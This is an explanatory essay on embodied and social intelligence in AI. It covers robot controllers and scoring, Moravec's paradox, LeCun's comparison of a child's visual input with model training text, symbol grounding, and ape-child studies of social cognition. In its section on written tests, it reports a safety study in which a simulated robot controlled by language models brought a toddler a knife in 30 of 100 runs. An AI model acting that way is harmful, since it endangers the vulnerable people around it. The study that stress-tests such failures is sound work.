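# Embodied and social intelligence in AI: physical common sense, robots and cooperation

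## What embodied and social intelligence are, and how AI systems are made to act

Embodied intelligence is the ability to perceive, move in and act on the physical world through a body, in real time. Social intelligence is the ability to understand, predict, communicate with and cooperate with others. AI systems have long lagged behind animals in both, and the gap is more noticeable now that these systems do well at abstract work. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Yet in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, frontier models controlling a simulated humanoid got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. Researchers disagree about what this gap consists of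 and how long it will last.

A squirrel that lands on a thin branch and shifts its weight as the branch bends shows embodied intelligence. A dog that follows a person's pointing finger to hidden food shows social intelligence. Embodied intelligence draws on physical common sense, the everyday knowledge of how objects behave, for example that they fall, block one another and persist when hidden. Infants only a few months old look longer at a scene in which one solid object seems to pass through another, which psychologists usually interpret as surprise. Social intelligence draws on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Most five-year-olds expect a friend to look for a toy where the friend left it, even if somebody has moved it since. Researchers often test physical common sense and theory of mind separately from the broader abilities.

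An AI system can have knowledge about the physical world without being able to act on it. For example, it may predict correctly that a full cup will spill if it tilts and still be unable to carry one across a room. This fits Moravec's paradox, the old observation that what people find effortless is often hard for machines.

### What a robot controller does

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links with a motor at each joint. Its degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move, in most arms one per joint. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study in which Anthropic gave language models control of several machines, used an arm with seven degrees of freedom, a four-legged robot with 12 and a humanoid with 29. Six numbers specify a hand's position and orientation, so an arm with a seventh joint can reach the same position and orientation in different ways, for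 instance by swinging its elbow around an obstacle. The arm ends in a gripper, often just two parallel jaws. Some robots have fingered hands, which can turn an object without letting go of it but need far more coordination.

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, use the example of a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. The controller of such a robot runs a loop:

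1. Sensors take measurements. Cameras record the cup and the table, encoders in the joints record the angle of each one, and some robots also measure force at the wrist or touch at the fingertips.
2. Software combines the measurements into an estimate of the state: where the cup is, where the arm is, whether the two are in contact.
3. A policy chooses the next action. A policy is the rule, learned or written, that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. The action might be a new position for the gripper, which another program converts into an angle for every joint.
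4. A low-level controller turns the target into motor commands and corrects small errors as the arm moves.
5. The sensors measure again, and the loop repeats.

Step 2 is hard because an image shows a cup's shape but leaves its weight and friction uncertain, and the robot's own hand often hides the cup just before contact. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), language models controlled two real arms and had to lift thin-walled bowls by pinching the rim. The gripper gave almost the same reading whether it held the rim or had closed on nothing, so the only reliable check was to try lifting. Weaker models often relied on the reading and wasted moves re-grasping a bowl they already held.

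A robot's failure doesn't show what caused it. Gao and colleagues point out that if the gripper closes but the cup stays on the table, the position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp may have been bad, or the arm may have moved too late.

Timing matters because the world keeps moving while the robot computes. The control rate is the number of new commands a controller issues each second, in hertz (Hz). Berman and colleagues estimated that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 Hz, or one command every 12 milliseconds. The language models they tested in mid-2026 managed 0.2 to 0.4 Hz, or one command every few seconds, too slow to stop a robot from falling. An arm bolted to a table can wait for its next command without falling, which is one reason why language models got further with arms than with legs.

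A robot with a high control rate can still be slow to react to new information. Many policies predict a batch of actions and execute part of it before using a new observation. π0, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, predicts 50 actions at a time. At 50 Hz, it executes 25 of them before planning again, so it acts for half a second without updating its plan, although the low-level controller keeps correcting the joints. If the policy also needs 100 milliseconds to compute, the first action in a batch is based on an observation 100 milliseconds old, the next on one 120 milliseconds old, and so on. If someone nudges a cup while the robot is reaching for it, the robot will probably miss.

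### Where the policy comes from

Engineers can write a policy by hand, based on an explicit description of the robot's mechanics. *Robot Learning* (2025), a tutorial, contrasts this classical approach with methods that learn from recorded sensor readings. The classical approach suits a factory arm that welds the same seam all day. It works poorly with objects that slip, sag or turn up in a different place each time, because nobody can write accurate equations for all the contacts involved.

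The standard way to collect examples for a robot to learn from is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records it. In the tutorial's data format, a recording holds the joint states, the actions, the video from each camera, a sentence describing the task and the number of frames per second. The sample script collects five one-minute demonstrations of a single task at 30 frames per second, or 9,000 frames. Real projects use more, and an interviewee in Scientific American describes somebody steering the robot through the task hundreds of times before a model trains on the results. The network learns to predict the person's next action from what the robot sensed.

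Simulation is the other main source of experience. A program computes the physics of a virtual robot and its surroundings, so a policy can learn by trial and error and fail thousands of times without breaking anything.

A robot model is a neural network trained on recorded robot actions to control robots. The best-known type is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contrasts this single network with the older pipeline of separate modules for seeing, planning and acting. In *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain also count as robot models systems built on video generators and systems trained at large scale in simulation across many robot bodies.

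A language model, by contrast, is a neural network trained mainly to continue text, though it now usually also takes in images and writes code. It doesn't have to be built for robots to control one; it only needs a way to send commands. Berman and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. The model can set the motor forces directly, write a program that controls the robot, train a new policy in simulation, or give high-level instructions such as "turn left" to a policy someone else has already trained. A coding agent, which is a language model with tools to write programs, run them and revise them based on the results, is well suited to writing the control program because the program runs at the computer's speed even when the model is slow to respond.

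Leet and colleagues used a simple channel in which the model submits seven numbers for each arm: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far the gripper opens. Other software works out the joint angles, trims any command beyond the hardware's limits and caps how far the arm can travel in one move. The model then receives new images and chooses again, up to 40 times. Berman and colleagues found that a model's score depended as much on the robot body and the channel as on the model itself, so a claim that a model "can control robots" means little unless we know how the model was connected to the robot.

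### How researchers score robots

The usual measure of a robot's performance is its success rate. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026), which presents a robot model, defines this in a typical way, as the share of trials in which the robot completes the full objective, usually over 10 to 20 trials per set-up. The measure is harsh for long tasks because one mistake at any stage fails the whole attempt. A robot with an independent 90% chance of completing each of five stages finishes 59% of its attempts, while one with an 80% chance finishes 33%. *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026), a simulated benchmark, notes that this compounding widens the gap between models whose underlying skill may not differ so much.

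Partial credit gives a model points for completing part of a task. When the task is to put three objects in a safe and close the lid, Leet and colleagues award 25% for each object and 25% for closing the lid. Each trial is scored by the highest stage it reached, even if the model later undoes the work. Their best models averaged 45% to 48%, but full completion was relatively rare, and the averages mostly reflect attempts that stopped partway.

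Partial-credit scores are also higher than full success rates on other tests. In the humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, the leading model scored 71.0 with partial credit and fully succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. On BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated set of household chores, the best team in a 2025 contest earned about 26% with partial credit and completed 12.4% of the tasks.

Partial credit gives more information per trial than pass-or-fail scoring. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites work in which it takes 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish a difference between two policies, but only 18 when graders score progress. It's best to report both the pass rate and the progress score.

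Some rankings use neither. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) rates policies by their odds of outscoring one another. GPT-6.2 Astra beats π0 at odds of about 100 to 1 on that index, while the best language model fully finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark. Both figures can be right, because outscoring an older system is much easier than finishing a task.

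Then there is the number of trials. If a robot succeeds in a share $S$ of $n$ independent trials, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{n}}$$

With 10 successes in 20 trials, the standard error is about 0.11, so the 95% margin is roughly 22 percentage points either way. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% success rate takes about 356 trials of each, under the usual statistical conventions. Many published comparisons use far fewer. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) criticizes papers for often giving a success rate with little or no information on the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success. Success rates also depend on whether the robot could retry and whether a person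 stepped in.

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of trials, but it is less realistic. Real robot arms sag and cameras drift out of calibration, and Leet and colleagues found that such imperfections caused problems for every model. Simulators also let researchers remove a difficulty on purpose. Berman and colleagues paused theirs while the models were thinking, to measure best-case ability without the delay. Headlines can blur the difference between simulated and real tests. The *AI Index Report* states that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks", but the figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, where the households are simulated.

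Written tests are an even poorer substitute. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in everyday situations, both in text and in control of a simulated robot. The models behaved well nearly every time in text. In the simulation they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so this rate doesn't measure how often models would fail in ordinary use, but the difference between the two formats is hard to dismiss.

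A video of one success is weaker evidence than any of these. A robot that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and people post the successful take. Rivière and Denain note that most demonstrations are short, heavily edited clips, sometimes sped up, and that they rarely show a skill carrying over to new objects or rooms. In one clip a robot turned a key in a lock without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to them that it had trained on that particular lock. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes a viral demonstration in which GPT-6 Astra painted the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, achieving the impressive result after five iterations. Such a clip does prove that the task is possible, which is sometimes new information.

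### Coordination and cooperation under conflict

A robot that hands a cup to a person needs all of the above and must also guess when the person has hold of it. This is a coordination problem, because the two want the same thing and the difficulty is uncertainty about the partner. Partners often solve such problems with a convention, an arbitrary rule that works only because all of them follow it, such as which side of the road to drive on.

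Shared conventions can make AI agents seem better at coordinating than they are. Researchers can test an agent with a copy of itself (self-play) or with a partner developed separately (cross-play). If one simulated driver has learned to keep left and another to keep right, each scores perfectly in self-play, but they crash when they meet. The demanding version of the test is zero-shot coordination, in which an agent must cooperate with an independently developed partner at their first meeting, with no joint training.

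Cooperation is a different problem when the parties' goals partly conflict. Suppose two fishing crews share a lake. If both hold back, each earns 3. If both overfish, each earns 1. If only one overfishes, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each crew earns more by overfishing whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), but if both overfish, each earns 1 instead of 3. This is a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating though all do better if all cooperate, and it remains even if each party knows the other perfectly.

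An agent's own earnings are a poor measure of cooperation, since the highest payoff, 5, goes to a crew that exploits a partner that holds back. The group's total is more informative. It is 6 when both crews hold back, 5 when one exploits the other, and 2 when both overfish. Researchers also count how often an agent cooperates and measure how much it loses to a partner that never cooperates.

### Four views of the gap

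Some researchers think AI needs a body, because understanding objects and space comes from acting on them. Others think it needs social interaction, because much of intelligence develops through dealing with others who have their own aims. Many builders of robot models think the missing ingredient is robot data, on roughly the scale of the text used to train language models. Isola (2026) argues in *Robot-Use Agents* that general-purpose language models could soon operate robots as they do other tools, but grants that delay and reliability are still problems.

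Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn about the world and other agents without interacting with them. They also disagree about whether robots are held back today by too few recordings of robots at work or by general models that are still too slow and imprecise.

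## The view that AI lacks what a body teaches

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This mismatch became known as Moravec's paradox. Most researchers who think AI needs a body begin their case with it.

Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been perceiving and moving for over 500 million years. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) quotes his remark that abstract thought "is a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". By these figures, natural selection has had about 5,000 times as long to refine movement as abstract thought. People use the older skills unconsciously, so they assume those skills are simple. Algebra feels hard because human brains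 are bad at it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun gives the example of symbolic integration, which science fiction writers once used to test a robot's intelligence. It turned out to be hard for people but fairly easy for computers.

In "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AI researchers were skipping most of the problem. They usually gave a program a symbolic description of the world and worked on the reasoning, but Brooks thought that producing the description was the larger task. The title refers to the fact that elephants have intelligence worth studying even though they don't play chess. He proposed building complete creatures from the bottom up, in layers that each connect sensors to motors and work before engineers add the next. His six-legged robot Genghis had a layer for standing and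 another for walking, and later layers let it follow people by their body heat. It kept no central map, because Brooks thought that the world is its own best model and a robot can look again when it needs information. Brooks later co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, but nobody has got from insect-like walking to reasoning by adding layers.

A 1963 experiment with kittens supports the idea that animals learn by acting. *Position: A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) cites the study, in which Richard Held and Alan Hein harnessed pairs of kittens to a carousel. One kitten's walking turned the carousel, while the other rode along and saw much the same scenery. Only the kittens that walked developed normal visually guided behavior, such as avoiding a steep drop. This is good evidence that moving matters for learning to move by sight, but much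 weaker evidence about reasoning.

### The embodied Turing test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Zador and colleagues, 27 neuroscientists and AI researchers including LeCun, propose testing animal behavior instead. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes their embodied Turing test if its behavior is indistinguishable from the living animal's. Each species has its own version, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

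The artificial animal would need to control its body, handle objects with a purpose and cope with situations it had never met. Zador and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that treats an empty plastic bag blowing across the road as an obstacle it must avoid no matter what, because it lacks the concept of a plastic bag. They also say that animals use energy more efficiently. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while training the language model GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to power a brain for about 5,700 years.

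They would start with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates. Worms already move toward food and away from threats, and more complex animals add further skills. The order is also practical, because neuroscientists have far more recordings of behavior and brain activity from mice than from people, and can use them both to define the test and to guide the design.

The boldest claim in Zador and colleagues' proposal is that matching animals' perception and movement would be most of the work of building general AI, and that getting from there to human-level thought would be a much smaller step. Drawing on Moravec, they reason that abstract thought depends on sensorimotor knowledge.

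Since 2022, language models have progressed to research-level mathematics, but nobody has built an artificial squirrel. So a machine doesn't need animal-level skill before it can do advanced mathematics. A defender of Moravec can reply that language models got the foundation of bodily experience indirectly, since people with bodies wrote the text they learned from. I find this plausible, but it doesn't support the roadmap of building animal-level AI first, because it means engineers can skip that stage. Nobody knows whether the step from an artificial squirrel to human-level thought would be small.

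Zador still holds this view. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), he points out that even the simplest animals live on their own for years, navigating and finding food without supervision. AI systems still can't do this.

### How much a four-year-old has seen

LeCun has quantified the argument, claiming that a small child has taken in more data through the eyes than a language model has taken in as text. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, and now runs AMI Labs, a company building an alternative to language models.

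LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, put the ratio at 50 to 1. Two years later, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, used the same method with different inputs:

| | March 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) of training text | $1 \times 10^{13}$ | $3 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| **Text, in bytes** | $2 \times 10^{13}$ | $9 \times 10^{13}$ |
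| Waking hours in four years | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve fibers, both eyes | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per fiber per second | 10 | 1 |
| **Vision, in bytes** | $1.15 \times 10^{15}$ | $1.15 \times 10^{14}$ |
| **Vision divided by text** | 58 | 1.3 |

The 2026 figure for vision comes from

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 1 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

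where 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The arithmetic is right in both years, but the child's lead has shrunk from 58-fold to 1.3-fold. More training text accounts for a factor of 4.5, and LeCun's tenfold cut to the rate per fiber accounts for the rest. LeCun (2025) was already using the lower rate that September. The old ratio is still in circulation, for instance in Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. By the summer of 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun was describing the two amounts as about the same.

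The comparison depends most on the data rate per fiber, which is uncertain. One byte per fiber per second comes to 16 megabits per second for both eyes. Other estimates put the optic nerves at 1 to 10 megabits per second, which would give the child between 8% and 80% as much data as the model. I conclude only that the two amounts are probably within a factor of ten or so of each other.

Byte counts are also a poor measure of information, because most of what a child sees in one second is nearly identical to what the child saw in the second before, while text is dense. In an interview with LeCun (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), Fridman objected that language is already compressed and might contain enough to build a model of the physical world. LeCun answered that language is too "low bandwidth" for that, and that most of what people know about handling objects never gets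 into words. So his argument depends on whether vision contains something that text leaves out, more than on which has more bytes.

A child gets far less data than a language model if we count words. Frank (2023) estimates that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words, while LeCun's model has read 20 trillion, over 300,000 times as many. Children clearly get a lot from something other than language. It could be their senses, but it could also be evolution. LeCun's comparison fits poorly with the paper he wrote with Zador, in which they stress that animals are born with most of the skills they need or learn them from very little experience. If so, what a child sees in four years is only part of its training.

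A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that the comparison also leaves out blind people and the images that models train on. Blind children receive almost none of LeCun's $10^{14}$ bytes and still grow up to reason normally. They do have touch, hearing and a body, so this counts against the importance of visual data but not of embodiment.

LeCun helped develop V-JEPA 2, the kind of model he prefers, at Meta. It was trained on a million hours of video, about 62 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, but it can't clear a dinner table either. A lack of video is therefore unlikely to be the problem. But a child's experience also differs from a collection of clips because it is continuous and the child chooses where to look and what to touch. LeCun himself describes eight-month-olds who repeatedly throw toys off a high chair and watch them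 fall.

LeCun told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that this reality could be simulated, so a physical body isn't required. He wants a world model, a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts what would happen next. A robot could use a good one to test plans before moving. V-JEPA 2 and related models learn to predict an abstract summary of a scene instead of every pixel, so they can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the path of each droplet when a bottle breaks. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him calling language models "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". That was too strong by the end of the year, when the best language model completed most of its attempts in Artificial Analysis's humanoid test.

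### Signals from inside the body

Besides seeing and moving, a body gets tired, hungry and hot. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers have neglected these internal states. They define internal embodiment as the persistent modeling of an agent's own internal state. In animals, internal signals keep the body stable and also shape attention, memory and empathy. *Neuron* published the paper on April 1, 2026, according to *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026).

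Kadambi and colleagues give the example of a dinner guest who asks where the salt is. A human listener works out what the guest wants, where the salt is relative to their own hand, and how to grip the shaker. The researchers think that language models handle the question as a pattern in text because they lack a model of their own body.

They also see a safety problem. Marco Iacoboni, one of the paper's senior authors, told UCLA Health that without internal costs an AI system has "no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors" (*AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*). The signals needn't copy biology, and a running measure of uncertainty or processing load would be enough if it constrained what the system did next.

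The evidence is thin. The paper's main illustration is a point-light display, about a dozen dots placed at the joints of an otherwise invisible human figure, which people recognize at once. An early version of Gemini 2.0 labeled it a constellation. Later versions did better, but when Kadambi and colleagues rotated the image by 20 degrees, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all failed. The illustration is a single picture tested on models that are now well out of date, but the paper also cites a larger benchmark of moving dots on which models scored far below people.

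The bigger problem is that recognizing dots tests vision, not internal embodiment. Kadambi and colleagues believe that people succeed because they know their own bodies from the inside, but they also mention that newborns can do it with hardly any experience of moving, which looks more like an inherited ability. The paper reports no experiment in which giving a language model internal signals improved anything. The nearest evidence it cites is from much simpler simulated agents, which helped each other only when researchers linked their internal states, so that one agent's distress affected the other.

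Kadambi and colleagues do propose tests that would be more to the point:

- An agent has an energy level and a temperature that drift over time, and must keep them stable by resting or finding food even when this interferes with its assigned task.
- Several agents share an environment where one's internal state affects another's, and researchers measure whether they help.
- A model has to monitor its own internal states, as opposed to just critiquing text it has already written.

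A robot vacuum that returns to its charger when the battery runs low would get some credit on a crude version of the energy test. A basic form of the idea is therefore easy enough to build, but whether a richer form would make models more careful or more cooperative is an open question. Kadambi and colleagues concede that more training and better architectures will probably fix failures like the one with the dots. They still argue that a model can describe warmth without ever having felt it, which better scores wouldn't change.

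### Does thought need senses?

Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether a mind could think without having sensed anything. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed a version of this question that matters for AI, the symbol grounding problem: what makes a symbol inside a computer mean anything? If the word "red" gets its meaning from seeing red, a program that has only processed the word alongside other words doesn't know what it means. Critics of language models, including LeCun, have used this to argue that such models don't really understand.

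Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, gives the argument two premises: language models lack senses, and genuine thought requires senses. He challenges the second by imagining a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses or mental images and thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing in this seems contradictory, so Chalmers takes such a thinker to be possible unless someone finds a hidden reason why it isn't. He then checks the obvious candidates, such as the theory that all concepts are partly sensory. In each case he finds good support for the claim that some thought depends on the senses or the body, but little for the claim that all thought does.

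Chalmers admits that his argument isn't conclusive, and he doesn't claim that language models think. He also accepts that a pure thinker couldn't fully grasp what red is or know how to ride a bicycle. Language helps a great deal, because a system that reads about water is connected to actual water through the people who wrote about it, but he thinks a system with language would still have both limits.

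Some evidence suggests that text conveys more about the physical world than one might expect. Chalmers cites work by Ellie Pavlick and others, who found that models trained only on text represent colors and spatial directions internally in nearly the same pattern as models also trained on images. He also reports that text-only models need surprisingly little extra training before they can use what they know to control a body. If that holds up, knowing about an action and knowing how to do it are more closely connected in neural networks than they seem to be in people.

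Much of the dispute depends on which claim is being made. Chalmers has a good case against the claim that a system without senses can't think. But someone who wants a robot to load a dishwasher can accept his whole argument and still maintain that the skill has to come from sensory experience, because Chalmers himself expects a thinker without senses to fall short on know-how.

### How well the paradox predicts

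Moravec's paradox describes a pattern in hindsight. Nobody has rated how hard a large, fair sample of tasks is for people and for machines, then checked whether the tasks that are easier for one tend to be harder for the other. People tend to remember the striking cases, like the computer that wins at chess but can't pick up the pieces. Plenty of tasks are easy for both, such as adding two small numbers, or hard for both, such as predicting the weather a month ahead.

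The paradox has a mixed record as a forecast of what machines will do next. People recognize speech and faces effortlessly, yet machines got good at both in the 2010s, long before they could do research mathematics. But in 2024, the paradox would have predicted progress in mathematics better than LeCun did. In his lecture that year, he listed "reasoning, planning, math" among the things language models are not good at. By the 2026 lecture, he was asking why AI could win the International Mathematical Olympiad but still not clear the table. He has a partial defense, since in his view systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best are no longer pure language models.

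A shortage of data could also explain the gap between writing and dishwashing. Text is abundant and recordings of robots at work are scarce, which would produce much the same gap even if evolution had nothing to do with it. If evolutionarily old skills are inherently harder to compute, more data will help only slowly, but if data is the bottleneck, the gap could close quickly once someone collects enough.

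Brooks has made a testable forecast. According to Scientific American, he wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

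## The view that AI lacks what living with others teaches

Some researchers think an animal's hardest problems come from other animals, not from the physical world, and that AI systems haven't faced those problems. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey came to the idea about animals through a puzzle about apes. Apes solve difficult reasoning problems in the laboratory, but the gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains of central Africa did little besides eat, sleep and play. Evolution tends to trim abilities that an animal doesn't use, so in *The social function of intellect* (1976) he asked what apes use their reasoning for.

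Humphrey didn't think tool use was enough to explain why apes are so intelligent. Chimpanzees fish termites out of mounds with sticks, but they learn to do this by trial and error or by copying an experienced chimpanzee, neither of which takes much reasoning. He thought dealing with other apes was harder. In his reading of Robinson Crusoe, Crusoe's real difficulties began when Man Friday arrived on the island.

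A termite mound stays much the same while a chimpanzee pokes at it, but another chimpanzee reacts, so the problem changes with each attempt to solve it. Humphrey compared this to chess, where a player has to think through the possible replies to every move. Each animal benefits from keeping the group together but also from outmaneuvering others within it. If animals that outwit others have more offspring, cleverness spreads, and the next generation needs more of it to keep up.

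The social intelligence hypothesis is that primates evolved their intelligence mainly to cope with one another. Species comparisons give it some support, since primates that live in larger groups tend to have a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. But a correlation with brain size doesn't establish which skills the extra brain is for. Humphrey himself mentioned awkward cases, such as orangutans, which are intelligent without having a very complex social life. A rival explanation is that primates needed intelligence to find seasonal fruit and extract food that is hard to get at. *The lemur baseline* (2020), a study of lemurs, treats the two explanations as compatible.

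### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) studied which skills set humans apart in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and a care center in Indonesia. The children could talk but were years away from school.

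Ten tasks tested physical cognition, such as keeping track of a reward as its location changed, choosing the larger of two quantities, or using a stick to get something that was out of reach. Six tested social cognition, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze, or working out what a person was trying and failing to do.

If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. Overall, they did better only on the social ones:

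| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for communicating with others and learning from them, and that children use these to acquire other human skills, from language to mathematics. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis. On this view, an adult can do algebra and a chimpanzee can't mainly because the adult could learn it from other people. The hypothesis also implies that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

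The gap between children's and chimpanzees' social scores depends heavily on one task, social learning, which had only three trials but makes up a third of the score. Without it, the gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. Herrmann and colleagues later explained that apes do learn from demonstrations but often solve the problem in their own way, whereas children copy the exact method. So part of the gap may come from children's preference for copying.

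The physical averages also obscure differences between tasks. When a reward was out of reach, 74% of chimpanzees used the stick to get it, compared with 23% of children. The children did better on the three causal tasks that required a judgment before any handling. Herrmann and colleagues grant that this could also mean humans are unusually good at reasoning about hidden causes in general, including other people's mental states.

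Other researchers have since given the tests to more species. Bonobos scored much like the other apes. Ravens also matched the great apes on both the physical and the social tasks, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), so an animal doesn't need a primate brain to reach that level.

### Shared intentions

Apes understand a good deal about one another. A chimpanzee will go after contested food only if a dominant rival can't see it. Such findings led Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, to argue that reading intentions isn't enough for human culture. They think humans are also motivated to share goals, attention and experiences with others. They call this shared intentionality, the ability to collaborate with shared goals and intentions. Two people carrying a table share an intention if they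 mean to carry it together and both know that they do.

Tomasello and Carpenter (2007), in *Shared intentionality*, illustrate the difference with pointing. If an adult playing a hiding game points at a bucket, a 14-month-old child infers that the hidden object is inside. Apes look at the bucket but don't make this inference. Yet they succeed when a person competing with them for the food strains to reach the same bucket. Apes seem to understand that a person wants the food, but not that a person is trying to help them find it.

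In another experiment, an adult stopped partway through a joint task. Children aged 18 and 24 months tried to get the adult to start again. The chimpanzees never did, and mostly tried to finish the task alone. Only three chimpanzees took part, too few to say much about the species.

### Whether the apes had a fair test

De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that Herrmann's tests put the apes at a disadvantage. The children sat with a parent, heard spoken instructions and dealt with a member of their own species, while the apes were alone, in confinement, and dealt with a human. De Waal and colleagues thought these differences would matter most on social tasks, and pointed to studies in which apes learned well from other apes.

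Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these differences also applied to the physical tasks, where the chimpanzees did about as well as the children. Of the differences, only the tester's species could explain a gap confined to social tasks. They had also measured how readily each participant approached unfamiliar people and objects. The children were shyer than the apes, and shyness didn't predict social scores. The one study that compared human and ape demonstrators directly had found no difference.

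This is a good answer about the tester, but it doesn't deal with upbringing. Children spend their first two years among people who point at things, hand them over and take turns. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, examined nine studies that compared apes with children, including Herrmann's, and found that in all of them the apes and children also differed in how they were prepared and tested. In one of the nine, on pointing, the two apes that had grown up in human surroundings did about as well as the children. Two animals are weak evidence, but other evidence also suggests that early life matters. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (2020) reports that adult chimpanzees that had a deprived first two years did worse on a test of flexible learning than chimpanzees raised by their mothers, even though both groups had lived in the same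 place for the previous six years.

Tomasello and Call (2008), in *Assessing the validity of ape-human comparisons*, had already answered a similar complaint from Boesch. They found no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence that apes raised by humans have more. This supports the use of captive apes, but it also supports the critics' argument. If growing up with people improves an ape's skills, upbringing probably explains some of the gap between apes and humans, though how much is still unknown. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, report that researchers don't yet know how long the effects of early trauma last or how much they reduce apes' cultural abilities.

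The dispute matters less for AI than for the study of apes. Herrmann and colleagues argue that humans are born with a talent for learning from others, in which case AI systems may need an equivalent. If their critics are right that even apes learn social skills from those they live with, the case that AI systems need social contact is stronger.

### Cooperative AI

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), mostly from DeepMind, set out a research program based on the idea that AI needs social skills. They observe that AI's most famous successes against other players were in chess, Go, poker and StarCraft, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A program that trains against copies of itself in such a game faces the improving rivals Humphrey described, but it never has a reason to cooperate. Humphrey saw this limit in his own comparison with chess, because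 chess players play only to win, whereas social animals partly adopt one another's goals.

Purely opposed interests are rare. Dafoe and colleagues point to a standard catalog of 144 games with two players and two choices each, and in the great majority the players share some interest. Yet when machine-learning papers cited work on multiple agents, around 10–15% of the citations went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

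The program centers on four capabilities, which they illustrate with self-driving cars:

- Understanding what others believe, want and can do: a car judges whether a pedestrian who is looking at a phone has noticed it.
- Communication: a car recognizes that a police officer's wave means it should go through the intersection.
- Commitment, or making promises that others can rely on: a driver lets a car into the lane because it can credibly promise to keep moving across.
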